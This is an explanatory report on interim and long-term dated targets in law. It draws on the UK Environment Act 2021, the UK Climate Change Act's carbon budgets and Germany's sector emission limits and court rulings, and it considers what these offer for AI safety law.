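# Interim and long-term dated targets in AI safety law

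## The parts of a dated target

A dated target in law is a duty to reach a measured result by a stated day. Legislatures have set such targets for greenhouse gas emissions, car exhaust and the share of new cars that run without petrol or diesel, often with interim dates before a distant final one. Laws on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are much newer, and they mostly use dates to fix when companies must begin to publish plans, report incidents or hire auditors. Whether an AI law could also require a result by a set date depends first on what such a target must contain.

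### Targets, start dates and capability triggers

An outcome target names a result and a date. Under the Environmental Targets (Fine Particulate Matter) (England) Regulations 2023, for example, the yearly average of fine particles in England's outdoor air must be no higher than 10 micrograms per cubic metre by 31 December 2040. (Fine particles, or PM2.5, are those up to 2.5 micrometres across.)

A start date is only the day when a duty or power begins to apply. Section 1 of the UK's Environment Act 2021, which lets ministers set targets like the one for fine particles, came into force on 24 January 2022, but it did not require the air to be any cleaner by that day.

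A capability trigger has no calendar date. Suppose a law required an AI developer to tighten its security once tests showed that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. That duty might begin next month or never, depending on the test results.

What counts as compliance depends on whether the law sets a start date or an outcome target. A company under a start date complies by carrying out the required procedure, even if the danger grows in the meantime, whereas a body under an outcome target can carry out every procedure it has thought of and still fail to comply.

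American AI laws base their duties on a few defined terms. The state laws and a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act define a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The laws of California, New York and Illinois define a large frontier developer as a developer of such models with yearly revenue above $500 million. A safety framework is a developer's written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. California's law defines catastrophic risk, roughly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion of property damage, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon.

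Researchers use "frontier" more loosely than the law does. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies it to general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. That standard rises as the field advances, while the legal threshold stays at 10^26 operations until a legislature or regulator changes it.

### What an outcome target contains

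The UK *Environment Act 2021* is a convenient model because it defines nearly every part of a dated target. A target under section 1 must specify a standard "capable of being objectively measured" and a date for achieving it. The Act requires at least one long-term target in each of four areas: air quality, water, biodiversity, and resource efficiency and waste. It separately requires a target for fine particles and one for species abundance.

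A dated target needs a duty-bearer, someone legally responsible for meeting it. Section 5 of the Act gives that duty to the Secretary of State, the senior minister, who must ensure that the targets are met. The Act could have bound polluters directly, as vehicle laws bind carmakers. Instead it binds a minister, who controls only some of what ends up in the air. In October 2021 the environment minister Lord Goldsmith told the House of Lords, Parliament's upper chamber, that natural sources and pollution from abroad alone contributed about 5 to 6 micrograms, particularly in the south-east of England. Hansard's *Commons Reasons and Amendments* (2021), the official record of that debate, shows that he cited this when rejecting a stricter target of 5 micrograms by 2040, which he thought nobody could meet in much of the south.

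Most of the text of the 2023 Regulations deals with the metric. They set a minimum number of monitoring stations for each zone, based on its population, and require air inlets to be between 1.5 and 8 metres high. Independent checkers must review the data, and a station's readings count only if they cover at least 85% of the year. England meets the target only if every relevant station is at or below 10 micrograms in 2040, after rounding to the nearest whole number. A station at 10.4 would pass, but a single station at 10.6 would mean that England misses the target. These rules settle in advance details that people would otherwise argue about in 2041.

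A government that lacks a metric may not set a target at all. Peers wanted soil on the list of priority areas. Goldsmith answered, according to Hansard, that the government had neither the baseline data nor an agreed measure of soil health, and so could not set a sound target by the Act's deadline. Baroness Bennett replied that existing monitoring of soil structure was enough to start with and that ministers could refine the target later. Lord Deben suggested giving soil a later date. Neither persuaded the government, and soil isn't among the four priority areas in the Act.

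A ceiling of 10 micrograms needs no baseline, since it is absolute. The second air target in the 2023 Regulations does need one: a cut of at least 35% in the population's exposure by the end of 2040, measured against the average for 2016 to 2018. For each year, officials average the readings at background stations (those away from any single busy road or factory) over three years, which evens out the weather. They then subtract the average for the three years ending twelve months earlier, using the same stations both times. Writing Δ for that yearly difference, the result is:

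Change in exposure (%) = 100 × (Δ2019 + Δ2020 + … + Δ2040) ÷ baseline exposure

Using the same stations on both sides matters because otherwise a government could bring the average down by opening new monitors in clean places.

A target is "long-term" under section 1 of the Act if its date is at least 15 years after the regulations that set it come into force. The air targets, set in 2023 for 2040, meet this test, but the species target does not, because the Act fixes its date at 31 December 2030.

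Interim targets are set in a separate document, the environmental improvement plan, which the minister must review at least every five years. Sections 11 and 14 require at least one interim target for each matter that has a main target, and the plan must always include one until the main target's date is less than five years away. Each interim target needs a measurable standard and a date, normally no more than five years ahead. The minister must also be satisfied that meeting it would make "an appropriate contribution" to the main target. The Act creates no duty to meet interim targets. Section 5 covers only the main targets, and the government's *Overview* (2025) of its delivery plans confirms that the interim ones are not legally binding.

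The minister publishes a yearly progress report, and the Office for Environmental Protection, an independent watchdog, publishes its own, to which the government must respond. Each main target also has a reporting date, by which the minister must state that the target has been met, that it has not, or that it is too early to tell. For both air targets, that date is 15 July 2041.

The Act deliberately makes a target harder to lower than to raise. Under section 4, a minister can lower a target only if meeting it would bring no significant benefit over meeting a lower one, or if changed circumstances have made the costs disproportionate. Setting a later date counts as lowering the target. The minister must publish reasons, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the new regulations. Raising a target also requires their approval, along with independent advice, but no such justification. Interim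 targets are much less protected, because the minister can replace them at any review of the plan by publishing an explanation.

If a target is missed, the minister has twelve months to publish a report that explains the failure and sets out steps to reach the standard "as soon as reasonably practicable". The sections on targets impose no fine. A legal duty does give campaigners grounds to go to court, as *Carbon emissions regulation in the UK* (Diski and Collington, 2024) points out about the country's climate law. The Ada Lovelace Institute commissioned that study for its work on AI regulation.

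Section 4 of the Act required ministers to lay drafts of the main targets before Parliament by 31 October 2022, but set no consequence for missing that date. Goldsmith had told the Lords that the government "cannot and will not miss" the deadline, yet it did not confirm the targets until 16 December. ClientEarth's *Overdue UK air pollution targets will fail another generation of children* (2022) put the delay at almost two months.

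### Why legislators add interim dates, and why some refuse

The main reason for interim targets is that governments are short-lived. Lord Deben, who chaired the committee that advises the UK on its carbon budgets (five-year caps on emissions), argued in Hansard's *Report (2nd Day)* (2021) that no minister then serving would have to answer for a target dated 2050. He recalled an earlier Labour government announcing zero-carbon houses for about ten years later. The Conservatives laughed because that government would not have to act on it while in office.

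The other reason is that a missed long-term target is reported so late. If England misses its 2040 air targets, the first formal statement is due in July 2041 and the explanation could come as late as July 2042, about nineteen years after ministers set the targets. Any correction would start only then. Baroness Brown, who led the push for binding interim targets, added that nature recovers slowly, so a late burst of effort can't make up for lost years the way a new technology sometimes can.

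Brown's amendment, only a few words long, added interim targets to the list of things the minister must ensure are met. The Lords passed it on 8 September 2021 by 203 votes to 181, but the Commons rejected it. In October she proposed a compromise that would have required a government that missed an interim target to consult the watchdog, publish the steps it meant to take and then take them. Ministers refused that as well, and the Act has neither version.

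Goldsmith had a reason for objecting beyond reluctance to be bound. He said that carbon budgets track one number, which a new boiler changes at once, whereas a peat bog or a native wood may show hardly any change within five years whatever anyone does. A government with a legal duty due in year five would therefore spend its money on whatever improves by then and put off work on slower habitats.

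Lord Krebs, an ecologist, had what seems to me the better answer, but a conditional one.

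## The UK Climate Change Act and its carbon budgets

The carbon budgets that Goldsmith contrasted with peat bogs come from the *Climate Change Act 2008*. These five-year caps are more binding than the interim targets in the Environment Act, because the Secretary of State has a duty to keep within each one. Three budget periods have now ended, so there are results to judge the caps by.

The Act followed a voluntary target, set out in Labour's 1997 manifesto, to cut emissions by 20%. By 2003 the government was clearly off course. Diski and Collington say this was because the environment department could not get the departments in charge of transport, industry and buildings to act. Campaigners at Friends of the Earth then drafted a bill with legal targets. Labour ministers resisted until David Cameron, the new Conservative leader, took up the cause as part of his effort to improve his party's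 image. In October 2008, 465 MPs voted for the bill and five voted against, according to *Factcheck* (2025) by Carbon Brief, a climate news site.

### The 2050 duty and the five-year caps

Section 1 of the *Climate Change Act 2008* requires the Secretary of State to ensure that the "net UK carbon account" for 2050 is at least 100% below the 1990 baseline. The Act originally required an 80% cut, but Theresa May's government raised the figure in June 2019 through *The Climate Change Act 2008 (2050 Target Amendment) Order 2019*. A 100% cut is commonly called net zero, meaning that the country must offset whatever it still emits that year.

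May did not need a new Act to do this, because section 2 lets a minister change the percentage by order if both Houses of Parliament approve. The minister must first take advice from the Climate Change Committee, the independent body that the Act created. The change must be based on significant developments in climate science or in European or international law or policy, unless it is made to reflect an adjustment to which gases, flights and voyages count. Cost is not a permitted ground, so a minister who simply thought the target too expensive would have to ask Parliament for a new Act.

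The baseline is slightly misnamed. Carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide count from 1990, but the fluorinated industrial gases count from 1995. The account also includes more than physical emissions:

Net UK carbon account = emissions − removals − carbon units credited + carbon units debited

A carbon unit represents an amount of emissions that someone has avoided, removed from the air or had permission to release. A government could meet its target by buying enough units, so section 11 requires ministers to limit how many can be used in each budget. Diski and Collington give that limit as 2.8% of the budget.

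Section 4 creates the interim targets. For every five-year period from 2008–2012 onwards, the Secretary of State must set a cap and ensure that the net UK carbon account stays within it. The first three budgets had to be set before 1 June 2009. Each later one must be set by 30 June in the twelfth year before its period begins, which gives governments about eleven and a half years to make policy and companies the same time to invest. Cameron's Conservatives wanted yearly targets because they feared that five-year ones would let one government pass the blame for failure to the next. Diski and Collington think this has arguably happened.

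The Committee, most of whose members are senior academics, recommends a level for each budget. Ministers must take its advice into account, along with the matters listed in section 10, which include technology, the economy, public spending and fuel poverty. If they set a different level, they must publish their reasons. The Committee also reports to Parliament each year on progress, and the government must respond to its recommendations but need not accept them. Cameron had wanted an independent body that could adjust the targets itself, but Labour kept that power for ministers.

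Section 13 of the Act requires the Secretary of State to prepare "proposals and policies" that he or she considers will enable the country to meet its carbon budgets. Once a budget is law, section 14 requires the Secretary of State to report to Parliament on these plans as soon as is reasonably practicable. The government chooses the policies, and the Act has no separate limits for transport, farming or industry of the kind that Germany adopted.

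Ministers can't easily undo a carbon budget. After the deadline for setting it, they can't revoke it, and they can amend it only if the basis for the original decision has changed significantly. Once the budget period has begun, only changes since its start count. After the period ends, they can't amend the budget at all.

The carry-over rules are looser for surpluses than for shortfalls. If emissions are below the cap, ministers may add some or all of the difference to the next budget. If emissions exceed the cap, ministers may borrow up to 1% of the next budget. In both cases they must first take the Committee's advice and consult the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

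### Seven budgets and their results

The table follows the government's guidance page *Carbon Budgets*, updated in July 2026. The limits are in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that weights each greenhouse gas by its warming effect.

| Budget | Period | Limit | Cut from 1990 | Result or status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2008–2012 | 3,018 | about 23% | Met, 36 below the limit (1%) |
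| Second | 2013–2017 | 2,782 | about 30% | Met, 384 below (14%) |
| Third | 2018–2022 | 2,544 | about 38% | Met, 391 below (15%) |
| Fourth | 2023–2027 | 1,950 | about 51% | Under way; final statement due by 31 May 2029 |
| Fifth | 2028–2032 | 1,725 | about 57% | In law since 2016 |
| Sixth | 2033–2037 | 965 | about 76% | In law since 2021 |
| Seventh | 2038–2042 | 535 | about 87% | In law since June 2026; delivery plan to follow |

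The 57% cut for the fifth budget is calculated by comparing its allowance of 345 million tonnes a year with the 1990 level of around 800 million. For the sixth budget, Carbon Brief gives a cut of 78% and the government gives 76%.

The third budget shows the whole cycle. The Committee had started work in shadow form before the Act passed, so it could advise quickly. Ministers considered its advice and the views of the devolved governments, then made *The Carbon Budgets Order 2009* on 20 May 2009, less than two weeks before the deadline. The order set the first three budgets. The third allowed 2,544 million tonnes over five years, or about 509 million a year. Section 5 of the Act required the budget covering 2020, which was the third, to average at least 34% below the baseline. On the government's current figures, it was about 38% below.

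Emissions for 2018 to 2022 then had to be counted in the official inventory. The Act gives ministers until 31 May of the second year after a period ends to publish a final statement, whose figures determine whether they have met the budget. The result came in 2024, fifteen years after the order. The account stood at 2,153 million tonnes (about 431 million a year), which was 391 million below the cap.

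Ministers also had until the end of May 2024 to decide what to do with the surplus. Had they carried all of it forward, the fourth budget would have risen from 1,950 to 2,341 million tonnes, or 468 million a year. That is more than the country had been emitting, so emissions could have risen for five years without breaching the law. The government still lists the fourth budget at 1,950 million tonnes. If emissions had instead exceeded the third budget, ministers could have borrowed at most 19.5 million tonnes from the fourth.

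In February 2025, the Committee recommended a level for the seventh budget, the most recent. Ed Miliband, then energy secretary, laid a draft order for 535 million tonnes on 2 June 2026, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a site that republishes parliamentary records. The Commons approved it by 238 votes to 94 on 24 June (CIBSE Journal, *MPs approve new target to cut carbon by 87% by 2042*), six days before the legal deadline. In the same debate, reproduced by Westminster Brief (2026), MPs considered regulations on international aviation and shipping, whose emissions count towards the budgets from the sixth onwards.

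The caps fall unevenly, by 12% between the fourth and fifth budgets and by 44% between the fifth and sixth. The second reduction is effectively larger than 44%, because the sixth budget also covers flights and shipping that the fifth leaves out. The drop is so uneven because the 2050 target changed. Ministers set the fifth budget in 2016, when the target was an 80% cut, and its level stayed the same after the target became net zero in 2019. The sixth budget was the first designed for net zero. Raising the long-term target without changing the existing interim ones therefore pushed much of the extra work into the 2030s.

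### Enforcement without fines

A minister who misses a budget must explain why in the final statement and then lay before Parliament a report on how the country will compensate for the excess in later periods. If the 2050 target is missed, the minister must give the same kind of explanation by 31 May 2052. As Diski and Collington note, there is no sanction for failure.

No government has yet missed a budget, so the important court cases have been about plans. Friends of the Earth, ClientEarth, the Good Law Project and the campaigner Joanna Wheatley challenged the government's October 2021 plan for meeting the sixth budget. The High Court ruled the plan unlawful in July 2022 because, according to Carbon Brief, the government had not published enough detail on how it would reach the target. Ministers issued a revised plan in March 2023.

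The Committee found credible policies for only about a fifth of the cuts the country needed over the following decade. The three organisations went back to court in February 2024 and argued that the new plan left out critical information about the risk that its policies would fall short, and that it relied too heavily on unproven technologies. In May 2024 the High Court found this plan unlawful as well and gave the government until May 2025 to produce another. After the 2024 general election the deadline moved to October 2025, when the government published its *Carbon Budget and Growth Delivery Plan*, which covers the fourth, fifth and sixth budgets.

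These rulings are the best evidence that a legal duty can matter without a fine. The sixth budget doesn't begin until 2033, and a court that could rule only on missed budgets could not have acted on it until the late 2030s. Because sections 13 and 14 require a plan now, judges could intervene eleven years before the period started. Their intervention was slow to take effect, though. The sixth budget became law in 2021, and the government needed three attempts and more than four years to produce its current plan. After each defeat, the government only had to produce a better plan, which would not necessarily lower emissions.

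Diski and Collington's interviewees disagreed about how much the threat of legal action matters. One said that ministers do consider possible legal challenges when they make decisions. Others complained that nobody knows quite what counts as a breach, which makes cases more expensive for both sides. Diski and Collington also point to Scotland, whose government dropped its own legal target of a 75% cut by 2030. That suggests that court cases over plans can't stop a government with enough votes from removing a target when it becomes too hard to meet.

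### How much the Act has reduced emissions

Diski and Collington reported in 2024 that Britain's territorial emissions, those released within its borders, had fallen by 49% since 1990. Only part of that fall is due to the Act, since emissions peaked in 1972 and were already falling when Parliament passed it. Most of the reduction came from electricity generation, as power companies switched from coal to gas around 1990 and again in the 2010s. Manufacturing also shrank while services grew, and factories used energy more efficiently, but few of these changes began as climate policy.

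The Committee has estimated that European Union rules contributed about 40% of the fall in emissions between 1990 and 2016. Some of the apparent progress also came from Britain importing goods it once made. Emissions from everything that British residents consume, wherever it is produced, fell by 36%, noticeably less than the territorial figure.

The large margins in the table are therefore weak evidence that the budgets had any effect. A cap cannot reduce emissions if it is set above the level they would have reached anyway. Someone who had helped design the Act told Diski and Collington that the first three budgets were "basically pointless" because their ambition was so low.

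A more favourable case for the Act doesn't depend on the early budgets. The Committee believes that the law was an important contributing factor, although it is not a neutral judge. Interviewees from government, industry and universities mostly agreed that the long-term target had guided companies' investment decisions. Offshore wind is the clearest example. The sector received price support and firm planning deadlines between 2010 and 2016, and Britain now has the world's second-largest market after China. Even there, the growth came directly from these specific policies, and the Act helped by giving ministers a reason to adopt them and making it harder for opponents to object. Most people who have studied the Act find this plausible, but none of these accounts quantifies its contribution.

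The fourth budget will be a better test. Its limit of 390 million tonnes a year is about 9% below average emissions for 2018 to 2022, and the easiest cuts, from closing coal plants, can't be repeated.

### The campaign for repeal

The cross-party agreement that produced the Act has ended. On 2 October 2025 the Conservatives announced that they would repeal the Act if they won the next election, which is due by August 2029. The Conservative Party's *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025) argues that the law forces ministers to adopt policies that raise energy bills and drive out industry, while emissions elsewhere keep rising. The party would replace the Act with a strategy that prioritises cheap energy.

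Labour called the plan an economic disaster, and environmental groups called it an act of national self-harm, according to the BBC's *Tories pledge to scrap landmark climate legislation*. Theresa May described it as a retrograde step. Bob Ward, in a reply on the London School of Economics website, objected that Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, had offered no analysis to support her decision.

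Carbon Brief rejects the claim that the Act forces particular policies, correctly noting that it contains no instructions on how to cut emissions. This doesn't fully answer the complaint. Section 13 lets ministers choose their policies but requires enough of them to meet the budgets, and courts have checked the plans of two governments. If every sufficient set of policies is expensive, the Act in effect requires the country to spend the money.

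So the dispute is about cost. The Committee's latest estimate is a net cost of £116 billion over 25 years, or about 0.2% of national income. Carbon Brief compares this with an estimate by the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official fiscal forecaster, that 3°C of global warming could make the economy 8% smaller by the early 2070s. The comparison isn't straightforward, because Britain produces around 1% of the world's emissions and can't prevent that warming by itself. Carbon Brief replies that countries that each produce 1% or less together account for about a third of the total, and that 69 countries now have framework climate laws. Neither side can say with much confidence whether those countries would do less if Britain repealed its own law.

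The Conservative position had hardened by late 2026. On 27 November Badenoch said that every Conservative candidate at the next election must sign a commitment to repeal the Act (Self, 2026, *Badenoch orders Tory candidates to sign ‘covenant’ on leaving ECHR*). Reform UK, which is to the right of the Conservatives and was leading the polls when the Conservatives made their pledge, also promises to abandon net zero. Its Treasury spokesman, Robert Jenrick, included "the net-zero order" in a list of 25 EU regulations that the party would repeal at once (Lynch, *Reform vows to scrap 25 EU laws*). If he meant the 2019 order, it is British legislation made under a British Act, not an EU regulation.

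Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, told the UN climate summit in November that Britain remained committed to net zero by 2050, as London Business News' *‘A bunch of waffling delegates’* reported. But his government's autumn budget cut the energy department's funding by about £3 billion, which means less support for heat pumps, boiler upgrades and solar panels, according to The Irish Times' *Cop out?* (2026). It also took £700 million from carbon capture projects. Ministers have thus kept every legal target while cutting funding for some of the measures meant to meet them. The government's delivery plan for the seventh carbon budget, which was still unpublished in July, will have to set out how to meet that budget with less money.

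None of the Act's safeguards would stop a repeal. Its limits on amending the target and revoking budgets apply to ministers, and a later Parliament can remove those limits by an ordinary majority.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's case study

Diski and Collington's study for the institute draws on a literature review, eight interviews and a roundtable. Most of it is about climate policy, and the direct comparison with AI is short. They argue that climate change and AI both span the whole economy. Regulators in both fields face powerful established companies, and the outcome depends on what happens worldwide, although Britain can still set an example.

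One of several findings that carry over to AI law is that a target needs data and institutions to be in place first. A person who had worked on the Act said it could not have been built without the data gathering and the environmental regulator that came before it. The Environment Agency dates from 1996, twelve years before the Act, and countries had already agreed how to count emissions. An AI law with outcome targets would start without most of this, and the counting method would be the hardest part to supply. Tonnes of different gases can be added into one total, but there is no accepted way to add a risk of cyberattack to a risk of biological misuse.

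The Committee is probably the easiest part to copy. Civil servants and companies trust it, MPs from different parties quote its figures, and campaigners used its analysis in their court cases. But interviewees thought that making its advice binding would have been politically impossible and undemocratic. One worried that the public might come to see even an advisory body of scientists as an unelected government. An AI committee with members from the field would face this objection and a second one about industry influence. Diski and Collington report that energy companies often knew more than the officials who regulated them, which helped the companies shape the rules. AI developers would have the same advantage, because they know far more about their unreleased models than any outside adviser does.

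Most interviewees praised the Act for fixing the targets in law while letting each elected government choose how to meet them. Some disagreed, because they thought that with so little of the "how" in law, businesses could not be sure that a policy would survive the next change of priorities. This complaint is relevant to AI because developers also have to commit money to data centres and chips years ahead.

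One interviewee thought the Act's greatest weakness was that it counts emissions where people burn fuel but does not limit oil and gas extraction. An AI law could make the same mistake if it measured only the harm that released models cause and ignored what goes into building them. Tradable permits for computing power might be one way to limit those inputs.

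## Germany's yearly limits for each sector

Germany's Federal Climate Protection Act of December 2019 gave most sectors an emissions limit for every year to 2030 and made a particular ministry responsible for each sector, an arrangement that lasted less than five years. Britain's carbon budgets instead cap the whole economy's emissions for five years at a time and leave ministers to decide who must cut them.

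### The 2019 Act

The original text of Germany's *Federal Climate Change Act (Bundes-Klimaschutzgesetz)*, published in English by the environment ministry (BMUV), required greenhouse gas emissions to fall at least 55% from 1990 levels by 2030. An annex divided the remaining emissions among energy, industry, buildings, transport, agriculture and waste. Transport, for example, could emit 150 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2020, then 5 or 6 million less each year until it reached 95 million in 2030. Energy had limits only for 2020, 2022 and 2030.

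Enforcement followed a yearly calendar. By 15 March the Federal Environment Agency published the previous year's emissions, and the Council of Experts on Climate Change, a panel of five independent specialists, had a month to assess them. If a sector was over its limit, its ministry had three months to present an "immediate action programme" that would bring the sector back within its limits in the following years. A miss therefore led to a plan by about the middle of the next July. Under the British Act, the final statement on a five-year budget can come 17 months after the period ends. (For energy, the German check ran only every three years.)

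An excess in one year also lowered the limits for later years:

Adjusted limit = original limit − (total excess so far ÷ years left until 2030)

If a sector exceeded its limit by 10 million tonnes with five years left, its limit for each of those years would fall by 2 million tonnes. When a sector stayed below its limit, the unused amount was added to its remaining yearly limits in the same way.

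The ministry only had to present a programme. The whole government decided which measures to adopt, and it could choose measures in a different sector. With parliament's consent, the government could also move part of one sector's allowance to another. The Act's only fine, of up to €50,000, was for breaking rules on supplying emissions data.

Companies had no duty to meet the limits. The Act binds public authorities and in principle not private parties, according to a translation of the government's bill from the Deutscher Bundestag (the federal parliament). The Federal Court of Justice has rejected a request for an injunction against two German carmakers, according to the law firm White & Case. The vehicle laws discussed later do bind manufacturers.

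### The Constitutional Court's order of March 2021

For the years after 2030, the 2019 Act only required the government to set further limits in 2025. Several groups of people, some very young and some living in Bangladesh and Nepal, complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. According to the court's summary, *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), they lost on one ground and won on another.

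The complainants lost on the argument that the state was failing to protect their lives, health and property. The court agreed that the constitution imposes a duty to protect them, and said that a policy which didn't aim for climate neutrality at all would be plainly unsuitable. But parliament has wide discretion over how to protect people and had not exceeded it. Bodle and Sina (2021) point out in *The German Federal Constitutional Court's decision on the Climate Change Act* that the right to this protection belongs to people alive now, over their own lifetimes, and not to future generations.

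The argument that succeeded was about freedom, and it went in steps:

1. Article 20a of the constitution obliges the state to act on climate change and to aim for climate neutrality. Parliament had given this a temperature limit by basing the Act on the Paris Agreement, whose goal is to keep warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C.
2. Carbon dioxide mostly stays in the air once released, so a temperature limit implies a roughly fixed amount that people can still emit. The German Advisory Council on the Environment had estimated Germany's share. The Act's limits would let the country use up most of it by 2030.
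3. Almost everything people do still causes emissions. The more Germany emitted before 2030, the more severely a later government would have to restrict daily life, and the constitution would require those restrictions.
4. The limits for the 2020s therefore already threatened the freedom of people who would be living under the later restrictions. One generation may not use up most of the budget with little effort and leave the next with a drastic burden.

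The court did not order a stricter target for 2030, because the estimate of Germany's share was too uncertain to be an exact test. It objected to the lack of a path for reductions after 2030. People and companies need to know early what reductions are coming to develop alternatives in time. Limits set in 2025 might come too late, and the Act did not say how far ahead they had to reach or when the government had to set the next ones.

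Parliament had until 31 December 2022 to specify how emissions would fall after 2030. It also had to decide the size of the later yearly amounts itself or give the government more detailed rules for setting them. This order protects interim targets much more strongly than anything in British law. A simple majority could repeal the UK Act, but the order would be a legal obstacle to a German majority that wanted to abandon the goal of climate neutrality.

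### The new targets and the sectors that missed them

Parliament amended the Act within five months and went further than the court had required. The August 2021 version, available in UNEP's *Federal Climate Protection Act (KSG)* (2019), a translation hosted by the UN Environment Programme, sets these targets:

- a cut of at least 65% from 1990 levels by 2030
- a cut of at least 88% by 2040
- net greenhouse gas neutrality by 2045, with negative emissions after 2050.

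The neutrality date is five years earlier than the previous goal, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany's Climate Action Law*. Yearly national targets, rising from 67% in 2031 to 88% in 2040, now fill the gap the court criticised.

The stricter 2030 target reduced that year's total allowance from 543 to 438 million tonnes. Of the 105 million tonnes removed, 67 million came from the limit for energy, 10 million from the limit for transport and only 3 million from the limit for buildings. Even so, transport and buildings are the sectors that have exceeded their limits.

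The cumulative results come from the latest review by the Council of Experts (Expertenrat für Klimafragen), *Prüfbericht zur Berechnung der deutschen Treibhausgasemissionen für das Jahr 2025* (2026). The table shows them beside the limits for 2030. All figures are in millions of tonnes, and a plus sign means a sector is over its limits.

| Sector | 2030 limit in the 2019 Act | 2030 limit now | Result for 2021–25 | Projection for 2021–30 |
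|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 175 | 108 | −96 | −187 |
| Industry | 140 | 118 | −65 | −85 |
| Transport | 95 | 85 | +61 | +187 |
| Buildings | 70 | 67 | +23 | +110 |
| Agriculture | 58 | 56 | −18 | −15 |
| Waste and other | 5 | 4 | −12 | −16 |
| Total | 543 | 438 | −107 | −5 |

Transport emitted about 730 million tonnes from 2021 to 2025, 61 million more than its combined limits of 669 million. That is an average of about 146 million a year. It still emitted 146 million in 2025, against a limit of 123 million, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Expertenrat* (2026), so its emissions had hardly fallen in five years. Buildings emitted about 535 million tonnes over the same period against combined limits of 512 million, including roughly 103 million in 2025 against a limit of 92 million.

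In July 2022, the transport ministry and the two ministries responsible for buildings presented immediate action programmes after both sectors had exceeded their 2021 limits. The Council of Experts considered the transport programme too inadequate to examine in detail. The Act provided no further sanction for a weak programme, and the ministry only had to write another one the next time its sector exceeded its limit.

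Under the adjustment rule, the excess also lowered later limits. Transport's excess of 61 million tonnes, spread over the five years from 2026, would take about 12 million off each year's limit. The 2030 limit would fall from 85 million to about 73 million, half of what the sector emits now.

### The 2024 amendment

The governing coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats proposed a reform in June 2023, and it took effect in July 2024. The amended law keeps the targets for 2030, 2040 and 2045 but changes what happens when emissions are too high. The Council now compares the combined projected emissions from all sectors with a single total of 6,199 million tonnes for 2021 to 2030. The government must adopt new measures only if the Council finds an overshoot in two successive years. The relevant ministries then have three months to propose measures, and the government must decide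 by the end of the calendar year.

The sector limits are still in an annex, and the Council still reports on them, but a ministry no longer has to produce a programme when its sector exceeds its limit. Each ministry must instead make an "appropriate contribution", which the Act does not define, to the national targets.

The government defended the amendment on grounds of flexibility and cost. In its explanatory memorandum, it promised a more systematic and efficient procedure, as quoted by Baumann Rechtsanwälte (2026), the law firm behind a new constitutional complaint against the amendment. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whether it comes from a lorry or a power station, so a country saves money by cutting first where cuts are cheapest. (AI risks have no such common unit, so an AI law could not trade one against another in this way.) People also keep cars and boilers for many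 years, so a ministry that had to correct a missed limit quickly might spend heavily on stopgaps. Another advantage of using projections is that the government may have to act before emissions exceed the total.

The 2019 Act already let the government act in other sectors and move allowances between them, so the case for flexibility is weaker than it looks. The amendment mainly removed the duty on a named ministry, which is what critics object to. In the law firm's view, surpluses in energy and industry now hide the failures in transport and buildings, where no legal pressure remains. The Council warned in 2024 that weaker ministerial responsibility could leave these sectors stuck with their existing technologies. Emissions rose in both sectors in 2025, by 2.1 million tonnes in transport and 3.4 million in buildings.

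This does not prove that the old rule worked better. Transport emissions were already flat when the transport ministry was legally answerable for them, and one bad year after the amendment, with a cold winter, is weak evidence of the amendment's effect. The critics' stronger argument is that the 2019 Act would have required programmes from both ministries by the summer of 2026 in response to the 2025 misses, while the amended Act required nothing from either.

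The amendment also did not change Germany's obligations under European Union law. The EU's Effort Sharing Regulation gives each country yearly allocations for emissions that come mostly from transport and buildings, and surpluses from power stations and heavy industry mostly don't count towards them. A table from the Deutscher Bundestag shows Germany below its allocations from 2021 to 2023, then 5.2 million tonnes over in 2024 and, provisionally, 33.6 million over in 2025. The Council's review puts the projected excess for 2021 to 2030 at 255 million tonnes. The climate Act provides for the government to buy allocations from other countries, so taxpayers may pay for misses that don't show up in the national total.

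### Court rulings and projections since 2024

While parliament loosened the duties on ministries, the courts enforced the national target more strictly. In May 2024 the Higher Administrative Court of Berlin-Brandenburg ruled for the environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe that the government's 2023 climate programme was too weak to meet the Act's targets, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law. The government appealed to the Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) and lost in January 2026. The judgment, *Klage auf Ergänzung des Klimaschutzprogramms 2023* (2026), holds that the national targets are binding and that environmental associations can sue to have a programme supplemented.

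The court found faults in the government's forecasts and a remaining gap of 200 million tonnes, according to osna.fm's *German Court Orders Government to Expand 2023 Climate Plan*. The judges examined whether the measures added up to the target. This was closer scrutiny than in the first British ruling, which was based on missing detail.

The cabinet adopted a new programme on 25 March 2026. In May, the Council of Experts on Climate Change concluded in *Compliance with emissions budget by 2030 not confirmed* (2026) that, even if fully implemented, the programme would not meet any of the statutory targets up to 2040.

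That spring, the Federal Environment Agency (Umweltbundesamt) projected in *Emissionsdaten 2025 & Projektionsdaten 2026* (2026) that Germany would stay within the 2021–2030 total by 3.8 million tonnes, down from 81 million in the previous year's projection. The Council calculated the margin as 4.5 million, or 0.07% of the total. A modest change in assumptions would erase it. For instance, energy emissions would be 38 million tonnes higher if wind and solar plants produced less than expected.

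The Council thought the assumptions for energy and buildings were too optimistic and expected an overshoot of 60 to 100 million tonnes. It called the overshoot marginal, but this was the first such finding under the new rule. A second finding in 2027 would require the government to adopt measures by the end of that year, with only three years of the ten-year period left, unless it had already adopted sufficient ones.

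Germany could also stay within the total and still miss the 2030 target, because earlier surpluses raise later allowances. The Agency projects a 62.6% cut for 2030, about 30 million tonnes short of 65%. Its adjusted allowance for that year is 459.2 million tonnes, but a 65% cut permits at most 438.6 million. The Council pointed out this conflict, and the law firm uses it in its complaint. A government could therefore pass an interim check based only on the total and still miss the target the check was meant to protect. Preliminary estimates by the think tank Agora Energiewende suggest that Germany may also miss its 2026 climate target, according to dpa-AFX's *'FAZ': Deutschland droht Klimaziel 2026 zu verfehlen* (2026).

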